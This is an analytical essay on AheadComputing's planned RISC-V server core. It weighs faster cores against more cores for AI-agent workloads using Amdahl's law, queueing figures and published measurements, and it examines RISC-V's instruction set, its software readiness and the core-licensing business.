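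AheadComputing has published no figures for its core's width, reorder buffer, instructions per cycle (IPC), clock speed, power or area. Without the clock speed, even a high IPC would not show how fast the core is. In a SemiWiki forum thread about the PC Gamer article, one reader suspected that a core with very high IPC would have too low a clock speed to gain much overall. Another reader was an engineer who had worked in the 1990s at Rise, a startup whose mp6 processor had a higher IPC than Intel's chips. The engineer said Intel had taught buyers that only clock speed mattered, and Rise could not change their minds.

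### Royal Core

The founders had already worked on an ambitious core at Intel. Marr's biography, which hist78 reproduces, describes an unnamed project to build a CPU core meant to give Intel's future products the lead in performance and performance per watt. heise online's *Leading Intel engineers found RISC-V company* gives the name "Royal Core", which it links to Srinivasan's and Dechene's jobs in Intel's Advanced Architecture Development Group. According to heise online, Intel has confirmed that the group existed, but there has been only speculation about its goals.

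Evidence from outside the founders' circle also shows that Royal Core was a real project. HotHardware's *Intel's Cobra Core Architecture Flashes Its Fangs For Future CPUs* quotes an Intel employee's LinkedIn posts about work on "Royal/Cobra Core", a new x86 architecture that was supposed to beat competitors on speed and power efficiency. Guru3D's *Intel Royal Core x86 Microarchitecture* dates the work to 2023 onwards. At least two of AheadComputing's founders appear to have had senior jobs on the project.

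Most of the other details come from the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead, which has published some real leaks but is often wrong, according to the Korean site Gamma0burst. The channel claims that Royal Core would have appeared in a desktop processor called Beast Lake, and that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, cancelled it. TweakTown's *Intel's scrapped Beast Lake CPU rumored with 2x IPC over Raptor Lake* repeats the claim that the core would have had twice the IPC of Intel's Raptor Lake. By Pollack's rule, such a core would be about four times as large. Intel never officially mentioned Beast Lake, and nobody has published a measurement of a Royal Core chip.

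Even the project's most discussed feature, "rentable units", is unclear. HotHardware and heise online describe several cores sharing the work of one thread, while TweakTown describes a large core that splits into smaller ones when there are many threads to run. A single design might do both, but only combining cores would speed up a single thread.

Some of Royal Core's ideas may have survived at Intel. In February 2026, Notebookcheck's *Jim Keller's Royal Core project* reported that an Intel job posting mentioned a "Unified Core team", and linked the team to rumours of a core that can act as either a performance core or an efficiency core. The posting shows that the team exists, but the team's connection with Royal Core is still a rumour.

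### Intel's "software defined super core"

Intel's patent application US20250217157A1 describes in detail one way for cores to share a thread. In its "software defined super cores", two or more ordinary cores act as one wide core when a program needs it. OC3D's *Intel patent unveils “Software Defined SUPER Cores” that boost “single-core” performance* presents this as an alternative to the two usual ways of speeding up a thread, a higher clock speed and a larger core.

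Software first divides the thread into blocks of instructions. A compiler can do this before or while the program runs, or a tool can modify an existing program. The software also inserts special instructions that specify which blocks the cores should run in parallel and which values to pass between them. In the shop's program, one core might multiply prices and quantities for one batch of orders while a second core does the same for the next batch.

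Each core has a small added module that handles this exchange. As Tom's Hardware explains, the modules communicate through a reserved region of memory, which Intel calls the wormhole address space, and ensure that instructions from different cores retire in the original program order. The operating system decides when to join the cores to run one thread and when to separate them again to run several threads as usual.

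Joining two four-wide cores avoids some of the complexity of an eight-wide core. During renaming, each four-wide core compares 6 pairs of instructions, for a total of 12, while an eight-wide core compares 28. But a value takes much longer to travel between cores than between units of the same core. A program whose blocks seldom need each other's results could run well on a super core. A long chain of dependent instructions would gain nothing, and might slow down if it had to cross from one core to the other. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel gives no figures for the speed-up but implies that two narrow cores could approach the performance of a wide one in some cases.

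Nothing published so far connects this method with AheadComputing. Neither Tom's Hardware nor heise online names the inventors or mentions the company. US patent applications normally appear 18 months after filing, so Intel probably filed this one between mid-2023 and mid-2024, when the founders still worked there. But Intel has many CPU designers, so the dates alone do not show that any of the four founders worked on the method. Even if they did, Intel would most likely own the rights, and AheadComputing could not simply use it.

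## Whether faster cores or more cores speed up agents

For agents, the choice between faster cores and more cores depends partly on the buyer. A developer waiting for an agent to repair a test cares about latency, the time one task takes. A data centre operator also cares about throughput, the number of tasks all its machines finish in an hour. AheadComputing's case for a faster core rests mainly on latency.

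### Amdahl's law

The company's argument follows from Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup a job of fixed size gets from extra cores. If a fraction S of the job has to run in sequence and the rest splits perfectly among N cores, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (S + (1 − S) ÷ N)

If a job takes 100 seconds on one core and 30 of those seconds are serial work, 64 cores cut the other 70 seconds to 1.1. The job then finishes in 31.1 seconds, a speedup of 3.22. Going to 128 cores saves only another half a second and raises the speedup to 3.27. The lecture notes in Mississippi State University's *Parallel Computing Theory* give the maximum speedup as 1 ÷ S, where S is the serial fraction, so this job can't exceed 3.33 however many cores it uses. Making each of the 64 cores 1.5 times faster shortens both parts of the job and raises the speedup to 4.82.

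This comparison favors the faster cores a little unfairly, because by Pollack's rule each is 2.25 times as large as an ordinary core, so 64 of them fill the space of 144 ordinary ones. But 144 ordinary cores reach a speedup of only 3.28 on this job, so the 64 faster cores still finish it much sooner. The two chips tie when about 1% of the job is serial, and the ordinary cores finish first only when the serial share is smaller than that.

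A single coding agent usually runs one tool at a time. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied a week of GitHub Copilot's records from June 2026, covering 13.5 million sessions and 775 million tool calls. When the model called tools, it called just one 93% of the time. Agents sometimes read several files at once, but they almost always ran builds and commands one at a time.

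But one command can keep many cores busy. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that an agent does through the command line. They picked tasks with a lot of code to execute and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. In the three tasks whose results they show, the sandbox's work took less time with more cores. So an agent that compiles large programs can gain from extra cores even though it makes its tool calls one at a time.

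### Thousands of agents at once

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but in 1988 Gustafson and Barsis observed that people with bigger computers tend to run bigger jobs. By their formula, N cores do N − S × (N − 1) times as much work as one core in the same time, if the serial part doesn't grow. With S at 0.3, 64 cores do about 45 times as much work and 128 cores do about 90 times as much, so doubling the cores roughly doubles the output, whereas the same doubling barely shortens a job of fixed size.

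A data centre that runs thousands of agents is in an even better position, because one agent's serial steps do not hold up another agent. If there is always work waiting, total output depends on the combined speed of all the cores. The 64 fast cores are then worth 96 ordinary ones, and the same silicon could have held 144. An operator who counts only tasks per hour should buy the ordinary cores, although every agent will run more slowly on them. (The chip makers disagree along these lines: NVIDIA argues for the fastest possible single thread, and AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* for more cores per rack.)

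The Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs agents at this scale to train and test its models. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes one unit of the company's system, which has about 160 machines with 30,000 cores. At peak times the unit holds around 380,000 sandboxes, more than twelve per core, which is possible because about 90% of the sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they request. No developer is waiting for any one of these agents, so DeepSeek has less reason than most to pay for a faster core.

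Extra cores do not always raise throughput. On machines with 64 and 72 cores, Raj and colleagues found that retrieval became a bottleneck beyond 16 or 32 simultaneous document searches. The searches were competing for the shared cache and the disk.

Faster tool calls also free GPU memory sooner, which can help operators as well as developers. An agent's stored calculations normally stay in that memory while a tool runs, and Chang and colleagues found that one Claude Code session with a large model could take up 11 GB of it. But people hold up agents for much longer than tools do. In production records of a coding agent, the same researchers found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools, and some pauses lasted overnight.

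### The Brown University experiments

Researchers at Brown University tested more cores and faster cores on the same machine in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, November 2026). They used an Intel Core i9-14900KS, a desktop processor with eight large performance cores and sixteen smaller ones, and ran the agents only on the large cores.

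A model may take different actions each time it attempts a task, which would spoil the comparison. The researchers therefore recorded a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to Terminal-Bench tasks and replayed the same answers in every test, while the tools ran for real. They kept the 39 of 47 tasks that the agent had completed without a model error. Their software simulated the GPU by inserting a delay before each answer, based on published measurements of Nvidia's B200. They subtracted these delays from the total time to get the "CPU-side" time, which still includes any time a tool spends waiting for a download or a disk.

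| Change | Speedup for one agent | Speedup for eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| From one core to four | 1.03 to 1.05 | not applicable |
| Core frequency from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | 1.154 | 1.341 |
| Faster shared cache and on-chip connections | at most 1.05 | up to 1.15 |
| Memory at twice the data rate | about 1.01 or less | not tested |

(These are changes in the median task. The eight agents had one core each.)

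For a single agent, going from one core to four gained less than 5%, and going from four to eight gained almost nothing. Running the clock 2.2 times as fast gained more, but the speedup was only 1.154. That figure slightly understates the effect of frequency alone, because it compares a slow run without multithreading to a fast run with it. The paper's table shows that without multithreading in either run, the median time fell from 12.05 to 10.28 seconds, a speedup of about 1.17.

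These speedups show how much of the CPU-side time depends on the core's clock. Suppose a fraction f of that time at 2.5 GHz shrinks in proportion as the frequency rises, and the rest stays the same. At 5.5 GHz, the task then takes (1 − f) + f ÷ 2.2 of its original time. For one agent, a speedup of 1.154 gives an f of 24%, and 1.17 gives 27%. For eight agents, 1.341 gives 47%. These are shares of the time at 2.5 GHz. At 5.5 GHz, the part that scales has already shrunk, so only about a seventh of the single agent's remaining time would respond to a still faster clock.

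Adiletta and colleagues suspect that waits for the caches take up the other three quarters of the time, because their profiling tool attributed 18% of clock ticks to waits for cached data. But the small caches inside a core run at the core's own frequency, so waits for them should also have become shorter. Faster shared caches and faster memory helped a single agent very little. Much of the remaining time was probably spent outside the processor, on downloads, disks and timers. Hong's package installations, which spent most of their time waiting, fit this explanation.

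The difference in speedup between one agent and eight is less certain than it looks from the medians. By the mean, the higher frequency made one agent 1.21 times as fast and eight agents 1.19 times as fast, nearly the same speedup. The mean gives more weight to a few long tasks, while the median ignores how long they are. With only 39 tasks, it is hard to say which is the better guide.

In the experiments, extra cores also raised throughput much more than they reduced latency. When one agent had all eight cores at 4.5 GHz, its average task took 24.1 seconds, compared with 25.4 on a single core. When eight agents had one core each, the average task took 29.0 seconds. Each agent was slower than it would have been alone, but together they did about seven times as much CPU-side work in the same time as one agent on one core.

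### Frequency and instructions per cycle

AheadComputing plans to gain most of its speed from instructions per cycle (IPC), but the Brown researchers changed only frequency. Under the Iron Law, a 50% increase in either would speed up a program equally, but different obstacles limit each.

A higher frequency speeds up everything inside the core, including long chains of dependent instructions that a wider core cannot speed up. It does not make main memory faster, so if a value takes 80 nanoseconds to arrive, the core waits 200 cycles for it at 2.5 GHz and 440 cycles at 5.5 GHz. A bigger reorder buffer or better prefetching may save some of that time, but neither a better microarchitecture nor a higher frequency shortens a download. IPC gains vary more from program to program than frequency gains do, so the Brown results could understate or overstate what a better microarchitecture would do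 for the same tasks.

Server buyers can't simply choose a higher frequency. Adiletta and colleagues note that Intel's server chips with a core related to the one they tested reach at most 4.2 GHz with 8 cores and 3.9 GHz with 64. Even on the desktop chip, raising the frequency from 4.5 to 5.5 GHz sped up a single agent by only about 4%, and with multithreading on, the median for eight agents got slightly worse.

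The study covers one desktop processor and one set of command-line tasks. Agents that search documents or analyse data may behave quite differently. The simulated GPU is another weakness, because each answer began after a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds regardless of prompt length, and the replay left out some of the CPU's work in running a real model. The estimate of a quarter is also rough. Without multithreading, raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 4.5 GHz saved a single agent 3.9 seconds per task on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.2 seconds.

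### When agents compete for cores

More cores look far more useful in a test by Choi and colleagues where agents had to share them. The researchers sent a new request every two seconds and gave the tools either 2 or 8 cores. Using 8 cores instead of 2 cut average latency by a factor of 13 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching a local copy of Wikipedia. The factor was 1.88 for repairs to software projects and only 1.04 for web search.

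Four times as many cores cannot do the computing more than four times as fast, so the rest of the gain on HotpotQA must have come from less competition for cores. With 2 cores, searches arrived faster than the processor could finish them, and the delays piled up. The Brown agent had a core to itself from the start, so extra cores had no backlog to clear. The two results are compatible because they measure different conditions.

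The gain from adding cores also depends on the model's speed. When Choi and colleagues made the model's replies take three times as long, the gain from 8 cores on software repairs fell from 1.88 to 1.09 times. Slower replies spread out the tool calls, so fewer of them competed for the CPU at once. Faster models will probably increase that competition and raise demand for both faster cores and more cores.

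Intel, which sells server processors with both kinds of core, stresses the problem of queueing. In *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, Eibschitz Segal argues that a faster core "cannot make a queue disappear". The article cites an analysis of 739 Claude Code conversations in which CPU processing and waiting rose from under 1% of latency with a single request to as much as 15% with 32 at once. Most of the increase came from queueing.

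That is true, but a faster core can make a queue much shorter. Suppose each job needs one second of an ordinary core on average, and jobs arrive at random. The standard formulas for queues give these average times from a job's arrival to its completion:

| Jobs arriving | One ordinary core | One core 1.5 times as fast | Two ordinary cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 every 10 seconds | 1.25 s | 0.77 s | 1.01 s |
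| 8 every 10 seconds | 5.00 s | 1.43 s | 1.19 s |

The faster core is the better purchase for the quiet machine, where jobs seldom wait. On the busy machine, either upgrade removes most of the delay, though a second core does slightly better. By Pollack's rule, adding a second core also takes a little less silicon than making the first one faster. A buyer would therefore need to know how heavily loaded the machines will be before choosing.

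Agents can slow each other down even when there are enough cores for all. Chang and colleagues ran the same software installation in eight Codex sandboxes on 128 logical CPUs. The job took 54 seconds on average when each sandbox had 16 CPUs to itself, and 66 seconds when all eight shared the 128. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was program scheduling, the shared caches or the memory. Adiletta and colleagues also got lower latency by giving each agent its own core.

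Multithreading also causes interference, because two threads on one core compete for its execution units. In DeepSeek's tests, this raised the latency of urgent tasks by 45%. Huang and colleagues cut the increase to 17% by keeping unrelated background work off the second thread. According to *TideSand* (2026), contention between sandboxes can change an agent's benchmark score.

Software can reduce some of these delays without new hardware. Choi and colleagues limited the number of tools running at once to the number of cores and queued the rest. Latency on HotpotQA fell by a factor of 3.2 on average. The same rule made software repairs 2.8 times slower, presumably because those tools spend part of their time waiting for something other than a core and could have shared one.

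### The gain over a whole run

For the user, what counts is the whole run, including the time the model takes. Amdahl's law also covers this case, with the tools' share of the run (25 to 65% for Raj and colleagues' coding agent) as the part that speeds up. If a core is 1.5 times as fast and all the tool time scales with it, the speedup at a 25% share is

1 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 1.5) = 1.09

and at a 65% share it is 1.28. If only part of the tool time scales, as the Brown results suggest, the gains are much smaller:

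| Tools' share of the run | All tool time scales | 47% scales | 25% scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 65% | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

For a ten-minute run, the best case in the table saves 2 minutes 10 seconds and the worst saves about 12 seconds. Which column applies depends on the work. The 65% share came from short programming puzzles, where the agent runs Python programs that mostly compute, so the true gain there may be close to 1.28. An agent that spends its time installing packages belongs nearer the right-hand side. Choi and colleagues measured CPU use in coding tasks at 22% of one core over the whole run, which gives a speedup of at most 1.08.

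The gain would be smaller in the largest set of records, the Copilot data, where Liu and colleagues attributed 85.4% of elapsed time to the model and only 4.7% to tools. A core 1.5 times as fast would speed up the run by at most 1.6%, and even an infinitely fast one by only 5%. Most tool calls were so short that they overlapped almost entirely with a model call, so speeding them up would save the user no time. The records come from Microsoft's code editors, so many of the tools presumably ran on developers' own computers rather than on the servers AheadComputing is designing its core for.

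Making a core 50% faster would be hard, requiring more than two improvements the size of Golden Cove's. For most of the coding agents measured so far, it would shorten the run by less than a tenth. An operator could still find that worth paying for if the agents are CPU-heavy and users are waiting for them. If the machines are crowded and nobody is waiting, spending the same money on more cores would probably help more.

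## Why the company chose RISC-V

AheadComputing's choice of RISC-V has less to do with speed than with who may design a processor and sell the design. A customer that wanted the company's faster core would have to move its software to RISC-V, which it can avoid by buying another x86 or Arm processor.

### What an instruction set decides

The instruction set affects one term in the Iron Law, the number of instructions a program needs. It also affects how hard some parts of a core are to build. x86 instructions are from 1 to 15 bytes long, so a core that decodes several at once has to find where each one begins. Arm's 64-bit instructions are all 4 bytes long and RISC-V's are 2 or 4, which allows a simpler decoder. Intel and AMD have still built wide x86 cores, with some extra silicon and power.

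Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, ran a new set of standard benchmark programs on one chip of each kind, using the same version of the GCC compiler. These are the averages for the integer programs:

| | Intel Xeon 8480+ (x86) | Amazon Graviton4 (Arm) | SpacemiT K3 (RISC-V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions needed, relative to x86 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Instructions per cycle (IPC) | 2.40 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
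| Maximum frequency | 3.8 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2.15 GHz |
| Estimated speed, relative to x86 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.22 |

(The last row applies the Iron Law to the other three and assumes that each chip ran at its maximum frequency.)

The Intel and Arm chips are about equally fast. The RISC-V chip is four to five times slower, but it needs only 8% more instructions than the Intel chip. Nearly all of the gap comes from its lower IPC and frequency, which is unsurprising for a chip used in mini PCs and single-board computers. The test can't separate the instruction set's effect on IPC from the microarchitecture's, so the instruction set may also account for some of the difference in IPC.

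RISC-V did worse on scientific programs. On average, both it and Arm needed 25% more instructions than x86, and RISC-V needed 4.4 times as many as x86 for a simulation of general relativity. Some of this gap may be due to the compiler. On the Intel machine, moving from GCC 13 to GCC 15 cut the instructions in a chess program by 79%.

### Who may build a core

Intel and AMD control x86 and do not license it to newcomers. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *RISC-V Is Sloooow* (2026) pointed out that patents on the first 64-bit version, from 2003, have expired. But a processor limited to that version's instructions could not run much of today's server software. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, for instance, needs vector instructions that Intel introduced with Haswell in 2013.

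Arm licenses finished cores to Amazon and many others, and sells a few companies, including Apple and Qualcomm, the right to design their own. The second kind of licence can lead to disputes. After Qualcomm bought Nuvia, Arm sued over whether Qualcomm's licence covered Nuvia's designs.

RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit, publishes the RISC-V standard. A company may keep the design of its RISC-V core secret and charge for it, as AheadComputing intends to do.

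As a startup that sells core designs, AheadComputing had little choice but RISC-V. It was unlikely to get the rights to x86, and to sell Arm cores it would need permission from Arm, whose main business is selling them. This is a stronger argument for RISC-V than the ones Marr gave in her interview with SiliconANGLE.

### Marr's reasons

Marr said that x86 has an unmatched range of software, but that supporting decades of old instructions makes it harder to innovate quickly. Engineers do have to spend time designing and testing for those instructions, but x86 cores are still fast, as the tie between Intel and Arm shows. A RISC-V server core is also complex. One commenter in todsacerdoti's thread thought the features it now needs are very similar to those of x86-64-v4, the highest standard feature level of x86. AheadComputing can leave out x86's instructions from the 1980s, but it still has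 to build equivalents of most of the modern ones.

She objected to Arm because one company controls it through licensing. A chip designer in the same thread thought a large company's only reason to develop a fast RISC-V core was that SoftBank, which owns Arm, might raise licence prices until designing a core became cheaper than licensing one. Another commenter thought Qualcomm and Nvidia were likely to develop one, Qualcomm because of the lawsuit and Nvidia because it already has many RISC-V engineers. If they are right, Arm's prices and behaviour will strongly affect how many customers AheadComputing can find.

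Marr also said that RISC-V is already widespread in microcontrollers, the small processors that manage one device or one part of a chip. Nvidia uses RISC-V for some low-level controllers in its current products, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). But Nvidia described these cores as doing jobs such as bookkeeping, which require them to be small and economical rather than fast. A microcontroller usually runs one program that its maker compiled. RISC-V's success in microcontrollers has therefore produced good compilers and engineers who know the instruction set, but not the databases and commercial programs that a server runs.

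### Extensions and the RVA23 profile

RISC-V has a base of a few dozen instructions for adding, comparing, branching, loading and storing. Multiplication, floating-point arithmetic, vector operations and much else are optional extensions.

RISC-V lets chip designers choose which extensions to include, which is useful for tiny controllers but inconvenient for servers. A software publisher who doesn't know which extensions a customer's chip has must either compile for the few that all chips share, and lose speed, or maintain several versions. A profile removes the uncertainty by listing the extensions that every conforming chip must have.

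RISC-V International ratified the RVA23 profile in October 2024. According to ERICI, a group that promotes RISC-V industrial computers, the profile makes the vector and hypervisor extensions mandatory. The hypervisor extension helps several virtual machines share one processor. Cloud companies use virtual machines to rent out servers, and often to keep one customer's agents separate from another's.

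Vector instructions can make a large difference to the programs that use them. In *Fedora build benchmarks on SpacemiT K3 (RVA23 hardware)*, kashyapc (2026) built OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in under 18 minutes on the K3. The same job took just over three hours on SiFive's P550, which has no vector instructions. The K3 was only about twice as fast on several other packages, and kashyapc puts the difference down to the vector and assembly code that OpenSSL's developers wrote by hand. (A Fedora build normally runs the package's tests as well as compiling it.)

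A profile covers only what programs and the operating system need from the core. Server software also needs every machine to start up, keep time and report device events in the same way. RISC-V International's *Server SoC Requirements* therefore requires, for example, a particular system of interrupts, the signals devices send when they need a core to respond. A broader Server Platform specification followed, and *V Questions with… RISC-V HPC Heavyweights Doug Norton and Dr. Nick Brown* (De Vile, 2026) lists it among the year's ratified standards. Much of this hardware sits outside the core, so AheadComputing's customers would have to supply it.

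RISC-V also lets designers add their own instructions and reserves part of its encoding space for them. SiliconANGLE reports that AheadComputing is working with hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to combine custom instructions with its microarchitecture. For example, a company that runs its own models might want an instruction that speeds up tokenizing. The risk is fragmentation, because compilers won't use a new instruction until someone adds support for it, and programs that depend on it will fail on chips that lack it.

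T-Head built the C910 with version 0.7.1 of the RISC-V vector extension, before the standard was final. The final version, 1.0, is incompatible with 0.7.1, so standard RISC-V vector code cannot use the C910's vector hardware.

### How slow existing RISC-V machines are

The RISC-V processors that outsiders can buy and test are far slower than good x86 and Arm ones. In January 2025, Chips and Cheese found that the P550 and C910 were slower than Arm's Cortex-A73 and Intel's Goldmont Plus, two older low-power cores of similar size. When compressing a 2.67 GB file, both were also slightly slower than Arm's much simpler Cortex-A55, which executes instructions in order. Much of the gap was due to low clock speeds, 1.4 GHz for the P550 and 1.85 GHz for the C910. Video encoding was also slow because the encoder had hand-written vector code for x86 and Arm but none for RISC-V.

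*RISC-V is sloooow*, by a Fedora Linux developer (Juszkiewicz, 2026), started a wider argument in March 2026. It reported that binutils, a package of basic programming tools, took 143 minutes to build on a RISC-V board and 29 minutes on an eight-core x86 machine.

The post drew corrections, including some from kashyapc, a colleague. The board was a StarFive VisionFive 2, which is not known for its speed. A faster board, the Milk-V Megrez, had done the job in 67 minutes according to kashyapc, or 58 according to the updated post. But Fedora's RISC-V builds skip link-time optimization, a demanding last step in compiling, to save memory and time, and RISC-V would look worse if they included it.

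Build times matter to Fedora because it releases a package only when every official architecture has finished building it, so one slow architecture holds up the rest. Juszkiewicz wants machines that can build binutils in under an hour with link-time optimization on, and that can run in a data centre without anyone having to visit to restart them. Fedora can't plan to make RISC-V an official architecture until such machines exist.

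The K3, which kashyapc tested in May and June, narrowed the gap. It built the GCC compiler in 64 hours, compared with 134 on the P550 and about 27 on x86. (The post calls this 2.9 times as fast as the P550, but the times work out at 2.1.)

RISC-V server chips are no closer to matching their rivals. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (Venieri, Madella and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the 64-core Sophgo SG2044, which it describes as the most advanced RISC-V server processor on the market. On several scientific workloads, the chip was 8 to 15 times slower than servers with Nvidia's Grace or Intel's Xeon processors. Those servers had 144 and 112 cores, much wider vector units and newer manufacturing processes. The Sophgo chip beat the Intel server at generating text with a language model, producing 17.4 tokens a second to the Intel server's 14.0, but that task usually depends more on memory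 than on the speed of a core.

These results are weak evidence against AheadComputing's plan because they come from small cores that run at low frequencies and are made with old manufacturing processes. The company proposes to use a large core instead.

### Faults in the instruction set

Some of the complaints in todsacerdoti's thread would apply to even the best RISC-V core. For example, a commenter, newpavlov, said the small page size "kneecaps" RISC-V. Pages are the blocks in which an operating system allocates memory. A core keeps a small table of recently used pages, and a memory access is slower when its page is not in the table. RISC-V's basic page is 4 KB, while Arm also allows 16 and 64 KB pages, which let the same table cover more memory.

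Others replied that x86 is fast with the same 4 KB page, and that a RISC-V extension, Svnapot, lets one table entry cover a group of neighbouring pages. newpavlov did not think this solved the underlying problem. Another commenter added that x86 does well despite its page size because its designers have worked for decades, and used a great many transistors, to hide the delays. AheadComputing is better placed than most startups to do the same because Dechene worked on memory execution at Intel.

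The complaint about misaligned access is harder to answer. An 8-byte number is misaligned if its address is not a multiple of 8, which often happens in network data and compact file formats. x86 and modern Arm cores usually read such numbers with little or no delay. RVA23 requires chips to support these reads but not to make them fast, and on some RISC-V chips they are very slow. GCC and Clang therefore generate code that reads the number in smaller pieces by default, even when they compile for RVA23.

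The commenter IshKebab replied that an instruction set can't guarantee the speed of anything, and could find no such guarantee for x86 or Arm. IshKebab thinks compilers should assume that RVA23 chips handle misaligned reads well, and expects buyers to avoid chips that don't. Developers can already enable these reads with a compiler option. A proposed extension, Oilsm, is meant to settle the matter, but newpavlov expects it to take many years to become common. Arm's central control, which Marr objects to, is an advantage here because Arm can largely decide what every maker's hardware does well.

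Even if AheadComputing builds a core that reads misaligned numbers as quickly as Intel's cores do, ready-made Linux packages compiled with the default settings would not use that ability. The total penalty is probably modest for ordinary programs, because Lin and colleagues counted only 8% more instructions. But they compiled specifically for the K3's cores, and packages built for RISC-V chips in general could do worse.

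### Software in late 2026

Most open-source software now compiles for RISC-V. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98% of Debian packages compile for RISC-V, which Debian made an official architecture in 2023. Juszkiewicz (2025) reported in December that over 90% of Fedora packages did, although developers had turned off parts of some test suites and were still getting Java to build normally.

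Ubuntu 25.10 required the RVA23 profile before any chip on sale met it, as Holwerda (2025) complained in *Ubuntu 25.10 to drop support for effectively all existing RISC-V hardware*. The first such chips arrived in 2026, and *Ubuntu now has official desktop images for RISC-V* (Sneddon, 2026) reported in October that Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, had begun to build experimental desktop versions. Many companies want a supported operating system for their servers, and RISC-V is further behind in that area. Red Hat's *RHEL 10 RISC-V developer preview* (2026) had reached its third release by October but was still a preview.

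Compiler support is better. GCC and LLVM fully support RISC-V and can generate vector code automatically, according to Venieri and colleagues. Of the 26 programs that Lin and colleagues tried on all three chips, one failed to compile for RISC-V. Language models also run on RISC-V processors without a GPU. Venieri and colleagues ran them with the open-source program llama.cpp, and De Vile mentions that Alibaba's research arm has run a model with 27 billion parameters.

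A CPU that works beside Nvidia's GPUs needs CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. Nvidia said in July 2025 that it was bringing CUDA to RISC-V but gave no date, according to RISC-V International's *Nvidia to bring CUDA platform support to the RISC-V* (2025). Frans Sijstermans, an Nvidia vice-president, said in RISC-V International's *NVIDIA on RVA23* (2025) that Nvidia wouldn't have considered the work without the RVA23 profile. Nvidia lacked real server hardware with slots for its GPUs, and Sijstermans asked manufacturers to build some.

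At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia said the requirements for such a machine included RVA23, the server specifications, hardware that keeps the CPU's caches consistent with data the GPU has written, and a way for GPUs to send data directly to one another. ServeTheHome guessed that wide use of RISC-V servers was still about two processor generations away. When NVIDIA (2026) announced CUDA 13.5 in November, it highlighted Vera Rubin and another Windows computer with an Arm processor as new platforms, but no RISC-V computer.

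### What a customer would have to move

Google's move from x86 to Arm gives the best idea of the work involved in switching instruction sets. Christopher and colleagues examined 38,156 changes that Google's engineers and automated tools made to its code. About 84% of them altered build and configuration files, often by a single line, and only about 1% adapted the programs themselves. Google recompiled everything from source. By the time of the study, it had moved about 30,000 of more than 100,000 software packages, and it found it could make good use of its Arm machines without moving them all.

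Moving to RISC-V would be easier for a company that has already moved to Arm, because much of the work is building tools and removing the assumption that every machine is x86. AI can do some of the remaining work. Google's agent, which used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, repaired 30% of 245 past build and test failures, and current models would probably repair many more. Fast vector code remained difficult to automate. Engineers also need machines to test on, and SiFive sells a development server, BigSky, for this purpose (Li, 2026, *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers with CUDA, Nvidia links*).

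Google had the source code for its programs, but the operator of a server for agents often won't have the source code for everything the agents run. A coding agent may install a Python package with compiled parts, download a browser to test a website, or start a customer's container image, and any of these may exist only for x86 or Arm. Programs written purely in Python or JavaScript cause little trouble once their interpreter works on RISC-V. If a compiled package has no RISC-V version, the installer may fail, or it may try to build the package from source, which can take many minutes instead of seconds.

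Emulation partly solves the problem of running x86 software on RISC-V. The emulator felix86 does this by translating the software's instructions, and Gloor (2026), in *A big month for RISC-V*, reported advances in October. But translation slows programs down. If a translated program ran at 60% of the core's normal speed, a RISC-V core 1.5 times as fast as its x86 rival would run it at only 0.9 times the rival's speed.

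A developer whose product runs on x86 also has reason to test it on x86. Google's engineers found that some tests failed on Arm because of tiny differences in arithmetic. They also found memory-ordering bugs that x86 had hidden. An agent that runs the developer's tests on RISC-V could waste time on failures that would never affect the product's users, or miss failures that would affect them.

CPUs that work alongside GPUs are an easier market in this respect, because they run a limited set of programs that the operator can compile for RISC-V. But if the GPUs are Nvidia's, those CPUs need CUDA. The most promising early customer may therefore be a cloud company that designs its own AI chips, since those chips don't need CUDA and the company controls the software for both the chips and the CPUs.

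## From a core design to a licensed product

AheadComputing was still developing its core in January 2026, so a cloud company could not yet put it into a chip. Once the core is ready, a customer will need years to build a chip around it.

A core licensor earns money mainly from the fees customers pay to use its design and the royalties they pay on each chip they ship. In the year to March 2026, Arm took in $2.3 billion from licences and $2.6 billion from royalties, according to heise online's *ARM*. SiFive, the best-known RISC-V licensor, is far smaller. Sacra's *Integrated Suppliers Capture RISC-V Value* puts its 2023 revenue at $38.2 million, about 60% of it from licences, 30% from design services and 10% from boards and tools. Royalties are SiFive's largest potential source of income, but they can take years to arrive.

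The business is attractive because a design can be sold many times. Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip profit forecast to grow at 48% CAGR from FY26 to FY29* (2026) quotes an analyst's view that once a design has worked in silicon, each further licence costs almost nothing to supply. The analyst was describing memory interfaces. This is probably less true of a large CPU core, because customers need more help with it and the licensor may have to adapt it to new manufacturing processes.

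### From a model to a test chip

A core usually starts as a performance model, a program that imitates the core's main parts and counts the cycles that software would take. Engineers can enlarge the reorder buffer in the model and see whether instructions per cycle rise. But detailed models are slow. A program of 12 billion instructions, which a fast core runs in a second, would take 33 hours on a model that simulates 100,000 instructions a second. Engineers therefore run short samples of programs, and the forecast can be wrong if the samples are unrepresentative.

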